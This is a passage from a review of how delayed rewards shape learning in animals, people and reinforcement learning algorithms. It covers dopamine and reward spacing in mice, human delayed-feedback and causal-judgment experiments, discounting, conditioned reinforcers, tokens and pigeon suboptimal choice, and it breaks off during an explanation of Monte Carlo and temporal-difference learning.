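In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found a similar rule in mice but explained it differently. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and got sugar water about a second after it ended. The next tone came about 60 seconds after the reward for one group and about 600 seconds after it for another. Both groups trained for about an hour a day, so the first had 50 trials a day and the second had 6.

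The mice with 600-second spacing learned to lick at the tone after 8.8 trials on average, and those with 60-second spacing after 94. Each group needed about an hour and a half in total, so leaving out nine of every ten trials did not slow learning. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after about 4 trials with long spacing and 36 with short. With an hour between rewards, however, mice needed 3.6 trials, more than the 1.3 expected if the number of trials fell in strict proportion to the spacing.

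Burke and colleagues varied the spacing between rewards but kept the delay from cue to reward fixed, so their results don't show how delay weakens learning. Because they studied cue learning rather than action learning, the results also don't show that widely spaced rewards would teach an animal to press a lever in fewer tries.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with 60-second spacing and only six trials a day still learned slowly, so the advantage of wider spacing did not come from having fewer rewards per day or more nights to consolidate them. Keeping such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their last trial made no significant difference. Extra tones that predicted nothing, played about once a minute during the long gaps, did not slow learning either. This is some evidence against one version of the competition account, although the tones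 came between trials rather than between the cue and its reward.

Their explanation is that the brain learns backwards from rewards. When a reward comes, the animal updates its estimate of how often the cue precedes a reward, p(cue | reward). It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often a reward follows the cue:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

For this to work, all the estimates have to cover the same stretch of past experience, say an hour. If 60 rewards came in that hour, each should count for about a sixtieth of the estimate, and if 6 came, each should count for about a sixth. So the animal learns ten times as much from each reward when rewards are ten times rarer, and the total it learns in an hour stays the same.

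One experiment tested this account against the information account. Burke and colleagues kept the tones about 60 seconds apart but followed only half of them with sugar water, which doubled the time between rewards. Under the information account, this should not change the number of rewards a mouse needs to learn, because the time with the tone and the time without it both double per reward. But the mice learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number.

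A rival account comes from temporal-difference learning, a family of algorithms that learn from prediction errors. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, had already used such models to challenge an earlier version of the backward-looking theory. They trained mice with an odour that was followed by water 75 per cent of the time. One group then got extra water without warning between trials, and licked less at the odour. Another group got the same extra water after a different odour, and kept licking as before.

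The difference in the probability of water with and without the first odour was 0.25 in both groups. A simple backward-looking measure was also the same in both, so neither measure can explain why the groups behaved differently. Temporal-difference models can explain the difference if they assign a value to the time between trials. Water that arrives without a signal raises the value of waiting, so the first odour adds less value. When another odour signals the extra water, the wait before that odour has a lower value.

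How well these models work depends on how they represent the situation. A version that left out the time between trials predicted no drop in either group, and a version with perfect timing across the whole interval predicted a drop in both. Qian and colleagues found that artificial neural networks trained to make temporal-difference predictions developed representations similar to those in their best hand-built model, which makes the choice of representation look less arbitrary.

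But their experiments did not test the effect of spacing. Burke and colleagues tried a temporal-difference model, which failed to reproduce that effect even though it represented the time between trials. The model came close to the behavioural data when they made its learning rate rise in proportion to the spacing, but they object that nothing in the theory justifies this adjustment. Each side can explain its own main result, but neither has yet shown that one model explains both. A backward-looking learner also still needs some record of the cue when the reward arrives, so it may need a trace or memory that fades with delay.

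### What each account would have a designer change

Suppose a trainer wants a rat to press a lever, but the feeder takes 20 seconds to deliver a pellet. If the delay weakens learning because the trace of the press fades, the best solution is a faster feeder. Failing that, the trainer can make the act last longer, for example by requiring the rat to hold the lever down until the food comes, so that part of the act is still recent when the food arrives.

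If delay weakens learning because other events compete for credit, the trainer can keep the delay but make less happen during it. Johansen and colleagues recommend reducing distractions after the act and drawing attention to the act itself. A bare, quiet cage gives the rat fewer other things to do. A brief light straight after the press can make the press stand out, but a light just before the pellet would be a mistake. On Baum's account, the trainer should consider the whole session instead, removing any food that comes without pressing and making sure that more pressing reliably brings more food.

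If Gibbon's ratio is right, the trainer could keep the 20-second delay and space the rewards further apart, perhaps by withdrawing the lever for several minutes after each pellet. Wider spacing should also help under the backward-looking theory, as should a distinctive food. When Burke and colleagues gave mice chocolate milk between widely spaced sugar rewards, the mice still learned about the sugar in about 12 trials, far fewer than they would have needed if every sweet drink had counted as the same reward. If learning depends only on a fading trace, there is no reason to expect spacing to help. The evidence for spacing comes from experiments with cues, so the trainer would be guessing that it applies to pressing a lever.

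Spacing helps a lot when pellets are expensive or the rat fills up quickly, because the rat can learn from a tenth as many rewards. It doesn't help a trainer who is short of time, because under the ratio rule the total training time depends only on the delay.

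## How do delayed consequences act on people?

Unlike rats, people can be told which action earned a delayed reward. For example, a manager can tell a saleswoman which contract earned her bonus. Researchers have to withhold such explanations to see how well people learn from delayed consequences alone.

### Learning without an explanation

Lehmann, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, tested whether a single reward can strengthen a choice that people made several steps earlier. Each person saw a series of images and chose one of two actions at each, until they reached a picture of a reward. On the first attempt, the third choice always led to the reward, whatever people chose, and the program then treated their three choices as the right ones. When people next saw the second image from that attempt, they repeated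 the choice they had made there 85 per cent of the time.

The simplest temporal-difference algorithms can't explain this, because they pass value back only one step per attempt. After one success, they would strengthen only the third choice and leave the second to chance. An algorithm with an eligibility trace can strengthen both at once. People weren't just repeating earlier choices out of habit. In a control experiment with no reward, they repeated the earlier choice 56 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance, although only ten people took part.

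The results were similar when sounds or positions on the screen replaced the images. But "eligibility trace" is used broadly here to include a conscious memory of what a person has just done. Three distinct images are easy to remember, and no irrelevant choices came between the second choice and the reward.

Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, made the link much harder to find. Forty people at Kyoto University made up to 501 choices between pairs of abstract shapes and saw a score of 0 or 1 after each. There were three pairs:

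- With A and B, choosing A earned a point at once.
- With C and D, neither choice earned a point at once, but choosing C earned one the next time a point was due on the third pair.
- With E and F, the choice made no difference, and the score depended on an earlier choice between C and D.

The point for choosing C came one to five trials later. Choosing C also did not affect which pair appeared next, so nothing on the screen showed that the choice had mattered.

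Almost everyone learned to choose A, but on average people chose C 49.5 per cent of the time. Nine people met the researchers' standard for learning by choosing C at least eight times out of ten in two successive blocks. Some of them may have done so by chance, since eight others met the same standard for D, which never earned anything. Only one person could describe the rule correctly afterwards. Twenty-six people came to prefer either E or F. For 22 of them, points had not come significantly more often after the preferred shape, so the preference may have started with a short run of luck and then persisted.

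Hirata and colleagues then explained the structure of the task to ten new people without telling them what each shape did. All ten met the standard, typically after about 105 trials. Simulated learners with a long eligibility trace also solved the task, so the scores contained enough information to find the answer. Most of the original forty people lacked the idea that a score might come from an earlier choice.

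They might have found it with more time or a stronger incentive, because the session was short and everyone got the same gift card regardless of how well they did. In an earlier experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, some gains and losses came exactly three trials late, and people were choosing well by their second session of 110 trials.

Changing how feedback is presented can make it easier to tell which choice earned a reward, even if the reward comes no sooner. In *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* (Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier, 2026), 142 people chose between symbols whose point values slowly changed. Four symbols gave their points immediately and four gave them two trials later, so a score often combined points from two choices. In one session people saw only the total, and in the other they saw the two amounts separately.

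In the first session, people who saw separate amounts chose the better symbol 71 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for those who saw totals. The difference disappeared when the groups swapped displays. Those now seeing separate amounts chose the better symbol 64 per cent of the time, and those now seeing totals chose it 65 per cent of the time. People who had started with the clearer display apparently kept some of what they had learned about the delay, while those who got it second improved only slightly.

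Maulhardt and colleagues compared two models of how people link delayed rewards to the choices that earned them. The first used a fading trace of past choices, which also gives credit to the irrelevant choice made between the right one and its reward. The second credited only the current choice and the one two trials back. This second model predicted people's choices better when they saw the reward amounts separately than when they saw totals. A mixture of the two models fitted best on average in every condition, although with totals it was not significantly better than the trace alone.

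### Feedback a few seconds late

A delay of a few seconds also seems to change which parts of the brain people use to learn. Foerde and Shohamy (2011), in *Feedback timing modulates brain systems for learning in humans*, found that people with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the striatum, had trouble learning from immediate feedback but not from delayed feedback. In healthy people, according to *Instrumental learning in social interactions*, the ventral striatum was more active when feedback was immediate, and the hippocampus was more active when it was delayed. *The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback* reports that patients with amnesia, who probably had damage in or around the hippocampus, had trouble with delayed feedback but not with immediate feedback.

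These findings fit the short synaptic traces measured in the striatum. If feedback comes too late for those traces, people may instead use the hippocampus to remember what they did. This would also explain why delay harms some kinds of learning more than others. *Does Acute Stress Impact Declarative and Procedural Learning?* reports that late feedback impairs category learning when people have to learn through practice, but not when they can use knowledge that can be put into words.

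The division is not clean, however. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* reports that the brain's electrical responses contain signs of prediction errors after both immediate and delayed feedback, so the two systems share some mechanisms. Evidence from rats also counts against the division, because hippocampal damage improved their learning with delayed food. *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* (Greville and Buehner, 2012) recounts one explanation, that a healthy hippocampus helps a rat to associate food with its surroundings, which competes with associating the food with the lever.

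### Instructions and causal beliefs

In 1989 Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson asked people to judge how strongly pressing a key caused a triangle on a computer screen to light up. Three-quarters of presses worked, but when the light was delayed by four seconds or more, people could not distinguish these presses from ones in a condition where the triangle was just as likely to light up without a press. More recent experiments have found that judgments of cause decline more gradually with delay. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance* (Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues, 2022), people rated how far their shots in a game caused explosions. The average rating was 66 out of 100 with a two-second delay and 45 with a six-second delay.

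People who give low ratings may still have learned the connection. Shanks and colleagues suggested that people took "causes" to mean "causes immediately", because computers usually respond at once. Buehner and May (2009), in *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams*, report that in their earlier experiments, delays of up to four seconds did no harm if people knew a delay was possible. In a later study by Buehner and McGregor, people who expected a long delay even gave higher ratings to a late effect than to a prompt one.

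Expectations matter because people have to decide which events belong together before they can judge whether one causes the other. Suppose someone divides a session into 20 short stretches and presses a key in every other one. Eight of the ten presses light the triangle, each time in the next stretch. If she allows for the delay, the triangle lit up after 80 per cent of presses and never otherwise. If she counts only what happens within each stretch, it lit up in eight of the ten stretches without a press and in none of the ten with one. The contingency then appears to be −0.8 instead of 0.8, so pressing the key seems to prevent the light.

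A late effect counts both against its true cause and in favour of some other one, which Buehner and May call an attribution shift. In their 2009 experiments, people watched a tank drive over sensor discs and judged whether the discs caused explosions that followed up to five seconds later. The instructions warned that unseen aircraft might also be dropping bombs. People were better at detecting the delayed relationship if they had first seen that explosions didn't happen without the discs, which made the aircraft a less plausible cause. Watching the delayed relationship for longer did not help, perhaps because people were pairing the wrong events and more examples gave them more wrong pairs.

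Practice helps even with very long delays when people already know which events to pair. In *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours* (Zhang and Rottman, 2023), 200 people imagined taking a medicine that might improve or worsen their arthritis pain. Once a day for 16 days, their phones showed them whether they had taken it and then, either straight away or about 3, 9 or 21 hours later, depending on their group, whether they were in pain. In one version, pain followed on six of the eight days with the medicine and two of the eight without it. In the other, these numbers were reversed. People learned more slowly with longer delays, but by the end all four groups had learned the relationship about equally well.

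Zhang and Rottman made the problem unusually easy, because participants knew they had to judge whether one medicine affected one symptom. Participants also wrote a short story about each event to help them remember it. Someone who gets headaches from a particular food has to consider dozens of meals to identify it, and may not think of food at all. Greville, Cassar and colleagues found in *Structural awareness mitigates the effect of delay in human causal learning* that clear boundaries between trials also help people learn what causes what over shorter delays.

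Knowing how an action causes a consequence can help people connect the two even when they are months apart. A gardener who plants tulip bulbs in October already knows that they flower in spring, perhaps because her neighbour told her. When flowers appear in April, she credits the bulbs and not whatever she did in March, without the flowers having to reinforce her digging directly. The flowers can still affect how she plants next time. If they come up well, she may plant more of the same variety, and if they don't, she may plant the bulbs deeper.

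People can also credit an outcome to a cause that they identify only afterwards. In *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* (Moran, Keramati and colleagues, 2019), people chose a pair of objects, and a hidden "ghost" picked one of the two. Each object opened two rooms that might contain treasure. Either object could have opened the first room, but the second room showed which object the ghost had picked. The treasure then affected people's later choices of that object more than their choices of the other.

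An explanation can help people connect a result to its cause after any delay, but if the explanation is wrong, they will credit the wrong cause. If the gardener thinks a new fertiliser produced the flowers, she will buy more of it after a good spring. Some people in Hirata's experiment wrongly assumed that the position or shape of an image predicted points, which may have kept them from finding the real rule.

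### Choosing between rewards at different times

Psychologists often describe delay discounting with the formula

V = A/(1 + kD)

where *A* is the amount of the reward, *D* is the delay, *V* is its present value and *k* sets how steeply the value falls. Suppose a man with a *k* of 0.2 per day can have either £50 tomorrow or £100 in 11 days. The £50 is worth 50/1.2, or £41.70, to him now, and the £100 is worth 100/3.2, or £31.30. He takes the £50.

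If he had faced the same choice 30 days earlier, he would have preferred to wait. The £50 would have been 31 days away and worth £6.90 to him, and the £100 would have been 41 days away and worth £10.90. The extra 30 days cut the value of the £50 to a sixth but the value of the £100 only to about a third. His preference switches when the £50 is five days away and both are worth £25. Although his tastes and the amounts haven't changed, he would now regret a plan he had made sincerely a month ago.

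An exponential curve, V = A e^(−kD), doesn't produce this reversal, because the ratio of the two values stays the same as long as the rewards are ten days apart. Reinforcement learning algorithms that use a discount factor also discount exponentially, so they won't reverse their choice simply because a reward has come closer.

Early studies found that both curves fitted people's choices reasonably well. Myerson and Green later proposed raising the denominator of the first formula to a power, which lets the curve fall more slowly at long delays. A person's *k* is also not fixed. Greville and Buehner asked 91 students to choose between hypothetical sums, such as £5,000 now or £10,000 in ten years, and adjusted the immediate sum until each student was roughly indifferent between the two. They did this for delays from one month to 20 years and summarised each student's answers as the area under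 a curve, where 1 means no discounting. The average was about 0.3 for £200 and 0.55 for £10,000, so the students were much more patient with the larger sum.

One remedy for preference reversals is commitment, making the choice early in a way that is hard to undo. The man in the example could tell the payer a month ahead to send only the £100. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green showed in 1972 that this works even with pigeons, which switched to the larger, later reward when they had to commit in advance.

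The man has to commit early. Four days before the £50 is due, he already values it more than the £100, so he would no longer agree to the commitment. The commitment also has to be binding, because he will probably cancel it if he can. Commitment can't help someone who prefers the smaller reward however far away both rewards are, because he would never choose to wait.

### Why a steep discount curve is not a steep learning gradient

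The discount curve and the delay gradient for learning are different, though people easily confuse them. Both fall quickly at first and then flatten, and both seem to show that a late reward is weaker. But learning gradients often cover seconds and discount curves months or years, and a person can have trouble acting on a delayed consequence without having trouble learning about it, or the reverse. A smoker may understand what cigarettes will do to his lungs in 30 years and still light one. A woman who would wait a year for a larger sum may have no idea which food gives her migraines.

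If one process produced both curves, people who discount steeply should also be worse at detecting delayed causes. Greville and Buehner tested this by measuring how steeply students discounted money and asking the same students to rate how effectively a button lit up a triangle after 0, 2 or 5 seconds. Ratings fell as the delay grew, and students who were sensitive to delay when the button usually worked also tended to be sensitive when it worked only half the time. But sensitivity to delay in the button task was not significantly related to how steeply students discounted money (r = −0.11).

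There was no correlation in a second experiment either, although students whose ratings held up well despite delay were also better at picking the true cause from three candidates. The two tasks were hard to compare, since one involved delays of a few seconds and the other involved imaginary money up to 20 years away. The results make a strong connection unlikely, but they don't rule out a weak one or a shared process that matters only at short delays. The rats with hippocampal damage, which learned better but chose more impulsively, are stronger evidence that learning and discounting are separate.

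### Prompt incentives in schools and clinics

Psychologists often advise parents, teachers and clinicians to reward people promptly. Steven Levitt and colleagues tested this with pupils in and around Chicago in *The Behavioralist Goes to School* (2016). Just before a test that mattered little to the pupils, the researchers offered them rewards for doing better than before. The offer raised scores when the reward would come straight after the test, but had no effect when it would come a month later.

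This is strong evidence that delay can destroy an incentive, but it isn't evidence about learning, because the pupils knew what the reward was for and decided how hard to try before anyone received it. Delay must have made the reward less attractive or made the pupils less confident of getting it. The offer came just before the test, so it could change only how hard they tried that day, and the experiment doesn't show whether prompt rewards would teach them to study more.

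Treatment for drug addiction provides a longer test. In contingency management, patients earn rewards for proving they have not used drugs, usually with a urine sample. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* describes a programme that paid points worth $2.50 for the first clean sample and $1.50 more for each one after that. Other programmes let patients draw for prizes, most worth about $1 and a few worth $100.

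These programmes work reasonably well. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies of methadone patients, in which rewards increased the number of clean samples with an effect size of r = 0.25. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, a later meta-analysis, found a similar effect on abstinence of d = 0.58, so the average patient in a programme did better than about 72 per cent of patients without one. The earlier r of 0.25 corresponds to a d of about 0.52.

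Prompt rewards appear to work better. The methadone meta-analysis found a stronger effect when rewards were immediate, and a 2006 meta-analysis by Lussier and colleagues found the same for voucher programmes targeting various drugs. But they also found larger effects with more valuable vouchers, and comparisons between studies can't fully separate the effect of delay from that of value. A clinic that can test a sample and pay within minutes may also have more staff, more money or more motivated patients. To isolate the effect of delay, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to prompt or late payment of the same amount.

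It is also unclear why promptness helps. Patients know the rules, so they don't need a quick voucher to find out what earned it. *Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Contingency Management for Patients* suggests that vouchers may suit people with addictions because these people tend to discount delayed rewards steeply. A drug works at once, while the benefits of staying sober may take months, so a voucher rewards sobriety sooner. But the patient gets the voucher only when she hands in a clean sample, perhaps days after she turned down the drug, and she must still exchange it for something she wants.

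## How do signals and tokens bridge a delay, and how can they mislead?

A clinic's voucher can encourage a patient before she exchanges it, and animals work for lights, sounds and objects that lead to food later. An event between an act and its reward can help by reinforcing the act, by making it easier to remember once the reward comes, or by showing the learner what to do next.

### Signals that reinforce

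A conditioned reinforcer, such as a light that predicts food, can teach an animal a new action even if the action never produces food. Researchers often prefer to study learning this way because eating can interfere with responding, according to Gonzalez et al. (2021) in *Elements of a compound elicit little conditioned reinforcement*. They also found that the effect depends on keeping the signal intact. After animals had learned about a compound of stimuli, one part alone reinforced responding hardly more than a control stimulus did.

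A conditioned reinforcer also has to come promptly after the response. In 1987 Royalty, Williams and Fantino had animals work through three stages, each with its own stimulus, and only the last stage ended in food. An unsignalled delay between the first and second stages reduced responding in the first stage by 77 per cent on average. A delay after the second stage reduced responding in that stage by 59 per cent. Responding in the other stages hardly changed, so the change of stimulus must have been reinforcing the responses that produced it.

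Edmund Fantino's delay-reduction hypothesis holds that such a signal is stronger the more it shortens the expected wait for food. Suppose food comes every 60 seconds on average. A light that comes on 10 seconds before food cuts the expected wait by 50 seconds, while one that comes on 50 seconds before food cuts it by only 10. A light that is always on is present at every meal but doesn't shorten the wait, so it shouldn't reinforce anything.

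If an animal can work for either of two signals, A and B, the hypothesis predicts that

share of responses for A = (T − t_A) / [(T − t_A) + (T − t_B)]

where *T* is the average wait for food from the start of the choice, and t_A and t_B are the waits that remain once each signal appears. With waits of 60, 10 and 50 seconds, the animal should make 50/60, or 83 per cent, of its responses for A. If the experimenter lengthens the period before either signal appears, so that *T* becomes 330 seconds, the prediction falls to 320/600, or 53 per cent. The signals still come 10 and 50 seconds before food, but both now remove most of the wait.

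But time to food can't be the only thing that matters. Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, also trained birds on three-stage sequences. In phases where the middle stimulus showed whether food would come at the end, the birds responded faster in the first stage, although the overall chance of food was the same. Three of the four birds responded faster in the first stage than in the last, which was much closer to food.

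### Events that mark an act

A sound that follows every choice, right or wrong, can help an animal learn even though it doesn't show which choice will bring food. Edgar (1984), in *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons*, describes how Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas discovered this in 1979. They picked up each rat as soon as it had chosen one side of a T-shaped maze. A minute later, they put it back in the start box and fed it there if it had chosen correctly. The rats learned very well despite the delay. In another experiment, the delay was two minutes, and rats learned even better if a two-second light or burst of noise followed each choice instead of handling. Rats that experienced none of these events did not learn.

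Lieberman and colleagues proposed that a surprising event makes a rat search its memory for a cause. The rat recalls the choice it has just made, and this extra attention makes the choice easier to remember when food arrives and the rat searches its memory again. They called this marking. Marking doesn't strengthen wrong choices, because no food follows them.

The researchers also tested other explanations. If the event only made the rats more alert, it should have worked at least as well 30 seconds after the choice as just after it, but rats learned significantly more slowly with the 30-second delay. A noise just before the choice helped as much as one just after it, perhaps because it drew attention to the black and white arms of the maze. But rats could also learn with a noise after the choice when both arms were grey and only the doors were black or white. They had already passed the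 doors when they heard the noise, so attention to their current surroundings couldn't explain the result.

Marking does not always work. Edgar found no benefit in eight experiments with pigeons in which a change on the response key signalled each trial, but a clear benefit in later experiments with no such signal. He suggested that the change on the key may already have drawn so much attention that a marker could add nothing.

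In *Marking and bridging versus conditioned reinforcement*, Williams (1991) compared marking with conditioned reinforcement. Four rats had to learn which lever was correct when a light was on and which was correct when a noise was playing. Once they had learned, he reversed the rule and they had to learn again. Food followed correct choices after 3, 6 or 12 seconds. The rats needed about 70 per cent fewer trials when a tone lasted from each correct choice until the food arrived, and about 60 per cent fewer when a tone of a second or less came straight after each correct choice. When either tone followed wrong choices as well, it made almost no difference.

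Williams's experiment is good evidence for conditioned reinforcement but weaker evidence against marking. The rats had already learned that the tone meant food, so hearing it after a wrong choice probably strengthened that choice and hid any benefit of marking. The levers also withdrew after every choice, which may have marked the choice well enough without a tone.

### Building a chain backwards

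Signals can also link several acts together. In backward chaining, a trainer teaches the last act first and adds earlier ones one at a time. Suppose she wants a rat to climb onto a platform, pull a cord and then press a lever for food:

1. She gives the rat food for pressing the lever, but only while a light is on. The light becomes a cue to press. It also becomes a conditioned reinforcer, because it predicts food.
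2. She turns the light off and lets a pull on the cord turn it on. The light reinforces the pull, and the rat then presses the lever and eats.
3. She makes the cord work only while a tone is playing, so that the tone becomes a cue to pull. She then lets climbing onto the platform start the tone.

Half a minute may now pass between the rat's climb and its food, but the tone sounds as soon as it climbs. If the trainer had taught climbing first and then withheld food until the rat also pulled the cord, the rat would have stopped getting food right after climbing before it had learned to pull the cord. The baboons that worked for food a day away had also learned what the signals meant when the delays were shorter.

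### Signals and tokens in practice

Rats can learn from delayed food without a signal, but a signal often helps. In *Acquisition of a spatially defined operant with delayed reinforcement*, Critchfield and Lattal (1993) trained rats to break a light beam for food that came 30 seconds later. The researchers chose this response because a lever moves and clicks, which might serve as an immediate signal. Every rat learned, whether or not a tone immediately followed the response, although the tone helped. Schlinger and Blakely found that, with delays of 4 and 10 seconds, rats that heard a brief tone responded more and needed fewer sessions to learn.

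Delays with no signal at all are hard to arrange. Killeen (1994) points out in *Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement* that removing the lever during the delay, to prevent extra presses, creates a conditioned reinforcer. A signal does not need to last for the whole delay. Williams reports that in experiments by Schaal and Branch, a brief signal worked about as well as a continuous one for delays of up to nine seconds, but the continuous signal worked better at longer delays. Brief signals were also more effective if the animals had first experienced continuous ones, so a trainer might start with a signal that lasts until the food comes and shorten it later.

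Tokens are signals that a learner can collect and exchange. A teacher might give a pupil a star for each finished page and let him trade ten stars for computer time on Friday. Each star comes at once and shows him how close he is to the reward. The teacher can also take stars away as a penalty.

In *Designing interventions that include delayed reinforcement*, Stromer, McComas and Rehfeldt (2000) observe that programmes to change behaviour in everyday life usually involve late rewards. They advise designers to use laboratory findings to work out when a late reward can control behaviour, when conditioned reinforcement is involved, and when a late reward can displace the effects of an immediate one. They suggest this could help encourage positive social behaviour and teach people to make better choices.

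Another method is to make the learner wait slightly longer each time. Newquist describes a study of five children in which, once a child consistently chose a large reward, the researchers increased its delay in steps of five seconds. Four of the children came to tolerate delays at least 35 seconds longer than before. Other researchers have successfully combined this method with signals or with an activity to fill the wait. But the children already knew how to get the reward, so the method helped them wait rather than learn what caused the reward.

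### Animals that treated tokens as food

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for exhibitions and television commercials. By the time they wrote *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. The paper describes how some of these animals learned a task and then became worse at it.

The Brelands taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. The raccoon had trouble letting go of the coin. He would rub it against the inside of the box, pull it out and clutch it for several seconds. When he had to deposit two coins, he would rub them together and dip them into the box, sometimes for minutes. This behaviour got worse over time, although it never earned him any food, and the Brelands gave up the exhibit.

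Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually earning food for every four or five coins. They worked quickly at first, but over weeks or months they began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to carry four coins six feet and did not get enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

Chickens had similar trouble with plastic capsules that they were supposed to peck off a slide. At least 20 per cent began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, usually only after the capsules had started rolling towards them. Other chickens, kept in a cage, had learned to swing a miniature bat at a ball for food. When the Brelands removed the cage, the birds chased and pecked the ball, which they had never been able to reach before.

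The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". They thought strong instincts for getting food had overpowered what the animals had learned. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, pigs root, and chickens pound insects and seed pods. These habits took more effort than the trained response and delayed the food, so under a simple law of effect they should have died out.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) suggested more specifically that the process resembled Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal for food comes to produce food-related behaviour. On this view, the training that made a coin a good signal for food also made the pig root at it. The explanation fits the ball-chasing chickens well, because the moving ball had often come before food. The two accounts are compatible, since conditioning could determine which objects become food signals and instinct could determine what an animal does with them.

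The Brelands' evidence comes from cases in their business, without comparison groups. For example, they did not test whether pigs would root at coins that had never led to food. Most of the chickens learned the capsule task without trouble, so tokens don't always cause this problem. It seems more likely when the token resembles something the animal would naturally handle as food.

### Pigeons that chose clearer signals over more food

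In 2010 Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall gave eight hungry pigeons a choice between two options, each of which turned on one of two colours for ten seconds. With the first option, one colour appeared 20 per cent of the time and food always followed it, while the other appeared 80 per cent of the time and food never did. With the second option, food followed each colour half the time. The first option therefore provided food on 20 per cent of trials and the second on 50 per cent.

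By the twelfth session, the pigeons chose the first option 96.9 per cent of the time, although always choosing it meant losing 60 per cent of the food they could have had. When the researchers swapped the options' sides, the birds still chose the first option 87.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed the colours so that each colour in the first option led to food 20 per cent of the time. The option provided as much food as before, but its colours no longer showed whether food was coming. The pigeons now chose it only 12.2 per cent of the time. They could evidently tell which option gave more food, but clear signals had outweighed the difference.

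Pigeons may value information, but that would not explain why they prefer clear signals more strongly when food is unlikely. If information were the reason, their preference should be strongest when the signals remove the most uncertainty. In 1999 Roper and Zentall gave pigeons a choice between clear and unclear signals, with the same chance of food either way. The birds chose clear signals 98 per cent of the time when that chance was 12.5 per cent, but only 68 per cent of the time when it was 87.5 per cent. Clear signals provide the same information in both cases, about 0.54 bits, because the outcome is equally uncertain at either chance.

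Stagner and Zentall suggested that the pigeons were responding to the contrast between the chance of food before the signal and the chance after it. The good colour raised the chance from 20 to 100 per cent, and the bad colour lowered it from 20 per cent to zero. But the bad colour appeared four times as often, so the gains and losses cancel out on average (0.2 × 80 = 0.8 × 20). The explanation therefore works only if pigeons give more weight to gains than to losses. They may, for instance, look away from the bad colour.

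A simpler possibility is that pigeons compare the best signal each option offers and largely ignore how often it appears. Stagner, Laude and Zentall (2012) report in *Pigeons Prefer Discriminative Stimuli Independently of the Overall Probability of Reinforcement* that the preference did not depend on how often the good signal appeared. The idea also fits results from several experiments in which the good signal in the clear option meant certain food, while a signal in the other option meant only that option's usual chance of food.

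| Chance of food with clear signals | Chance of food with the other option | Choice of clear signals |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 97% |
| 50% | 75% | 69% |
| 87.5% | 87.5% | 68% |
| 50% | 100% | No preference for the option with more food |

The preference weakens as the other option's signals become more reliable. It does not seem to weaken with practice, even after pigeons have had extensive training. Pigeons also prefer a 20 per cent chance of ten pellets to a certain three, although the gamble yields only two pellets on average. *Suboptimal Choice by Pigeons* (Zentall, 2013) treats this as a model of human gambling, in which a rare large win can be more attractive than a better certain payment.

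The coins and colours in these experiments were accurate signals, since depositing the coins did produce food and food always followed the good colour. But the animals followed the signals even when this meant getting less food. A trainer who uses a signal to bridge a delay therefore has to keep checking the outcome itself. If Stagner and Zentall had counted only how often their pigeons saw the good colour, the birds would have seemed to be doing almost as well as possible while they lost nearly 60 per cent of their food. Designers who add intermediate rewards to a learning algorithm face a related risk.

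## How do reinforcement learning algorithms carry credit back through time?

A reinforcement learning algorithm can link a late reward to earlier actions without any signals or tokens in between. The simplest methods wait until an episode ends and then update every step in it. Others pass value back from each state to the one before it. Many algorithms combine the two methods.

To see how the methods differ, suppose an agent passes through 50 states in a fixed order and gets a reward of 1 as it leaves the last one. All its value estimates start at 0. Rewards are not discounted, so the correct value of every state is 1.

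### Learning from the full return

Monte Carlo learning waits until the end of the episode and then moves the value of each state towards the return that followed it:

v(s_t) ← v(s_t) + α [G_t − v(s_t)]

The learning rate, α, sets how far each update moves the estimate. If α is 0.1, every value in the chain rises from 0 to 0.1 after one episode and passes 0.5 after seven, so the values of states far from the reward rise as quickly as those of states next to it.

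The method has no bias, because a state's value is by definition the average of the returns that follow it. But single returns can be very noisy. If each of the first 49 states also gave a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct values would stay the same, but the return from the first state would have a standard deviation of 7. The agent would then need about 4,900 episodes to estimate that state's value with a standard error of 0.1.

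Delay can also make more estimates noisy. An unpredictable final reward makes the returns noisier for every state along the routes that lead to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows that the number of affected states can grow exponentially with the delay.

### Learning each value from the next

One-step temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end of the episode. After each step, it moves the value of the state the agent has just left towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

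v(s_t) ← v(s_t) + α [r_t + γ v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)]

The part in square brackets is the prediction error. In the first episode on the chain, this error is zero until the agent leaves the last state, whose value then rises to 0.1. In the second episode, the value of the 49th state rises to 0.01, a tenth of its neighbour's value. Information about the reward moves back one state per episode, so the first state's value doesn't change until the fiftieth episode, when it rises by only 0.1^50.

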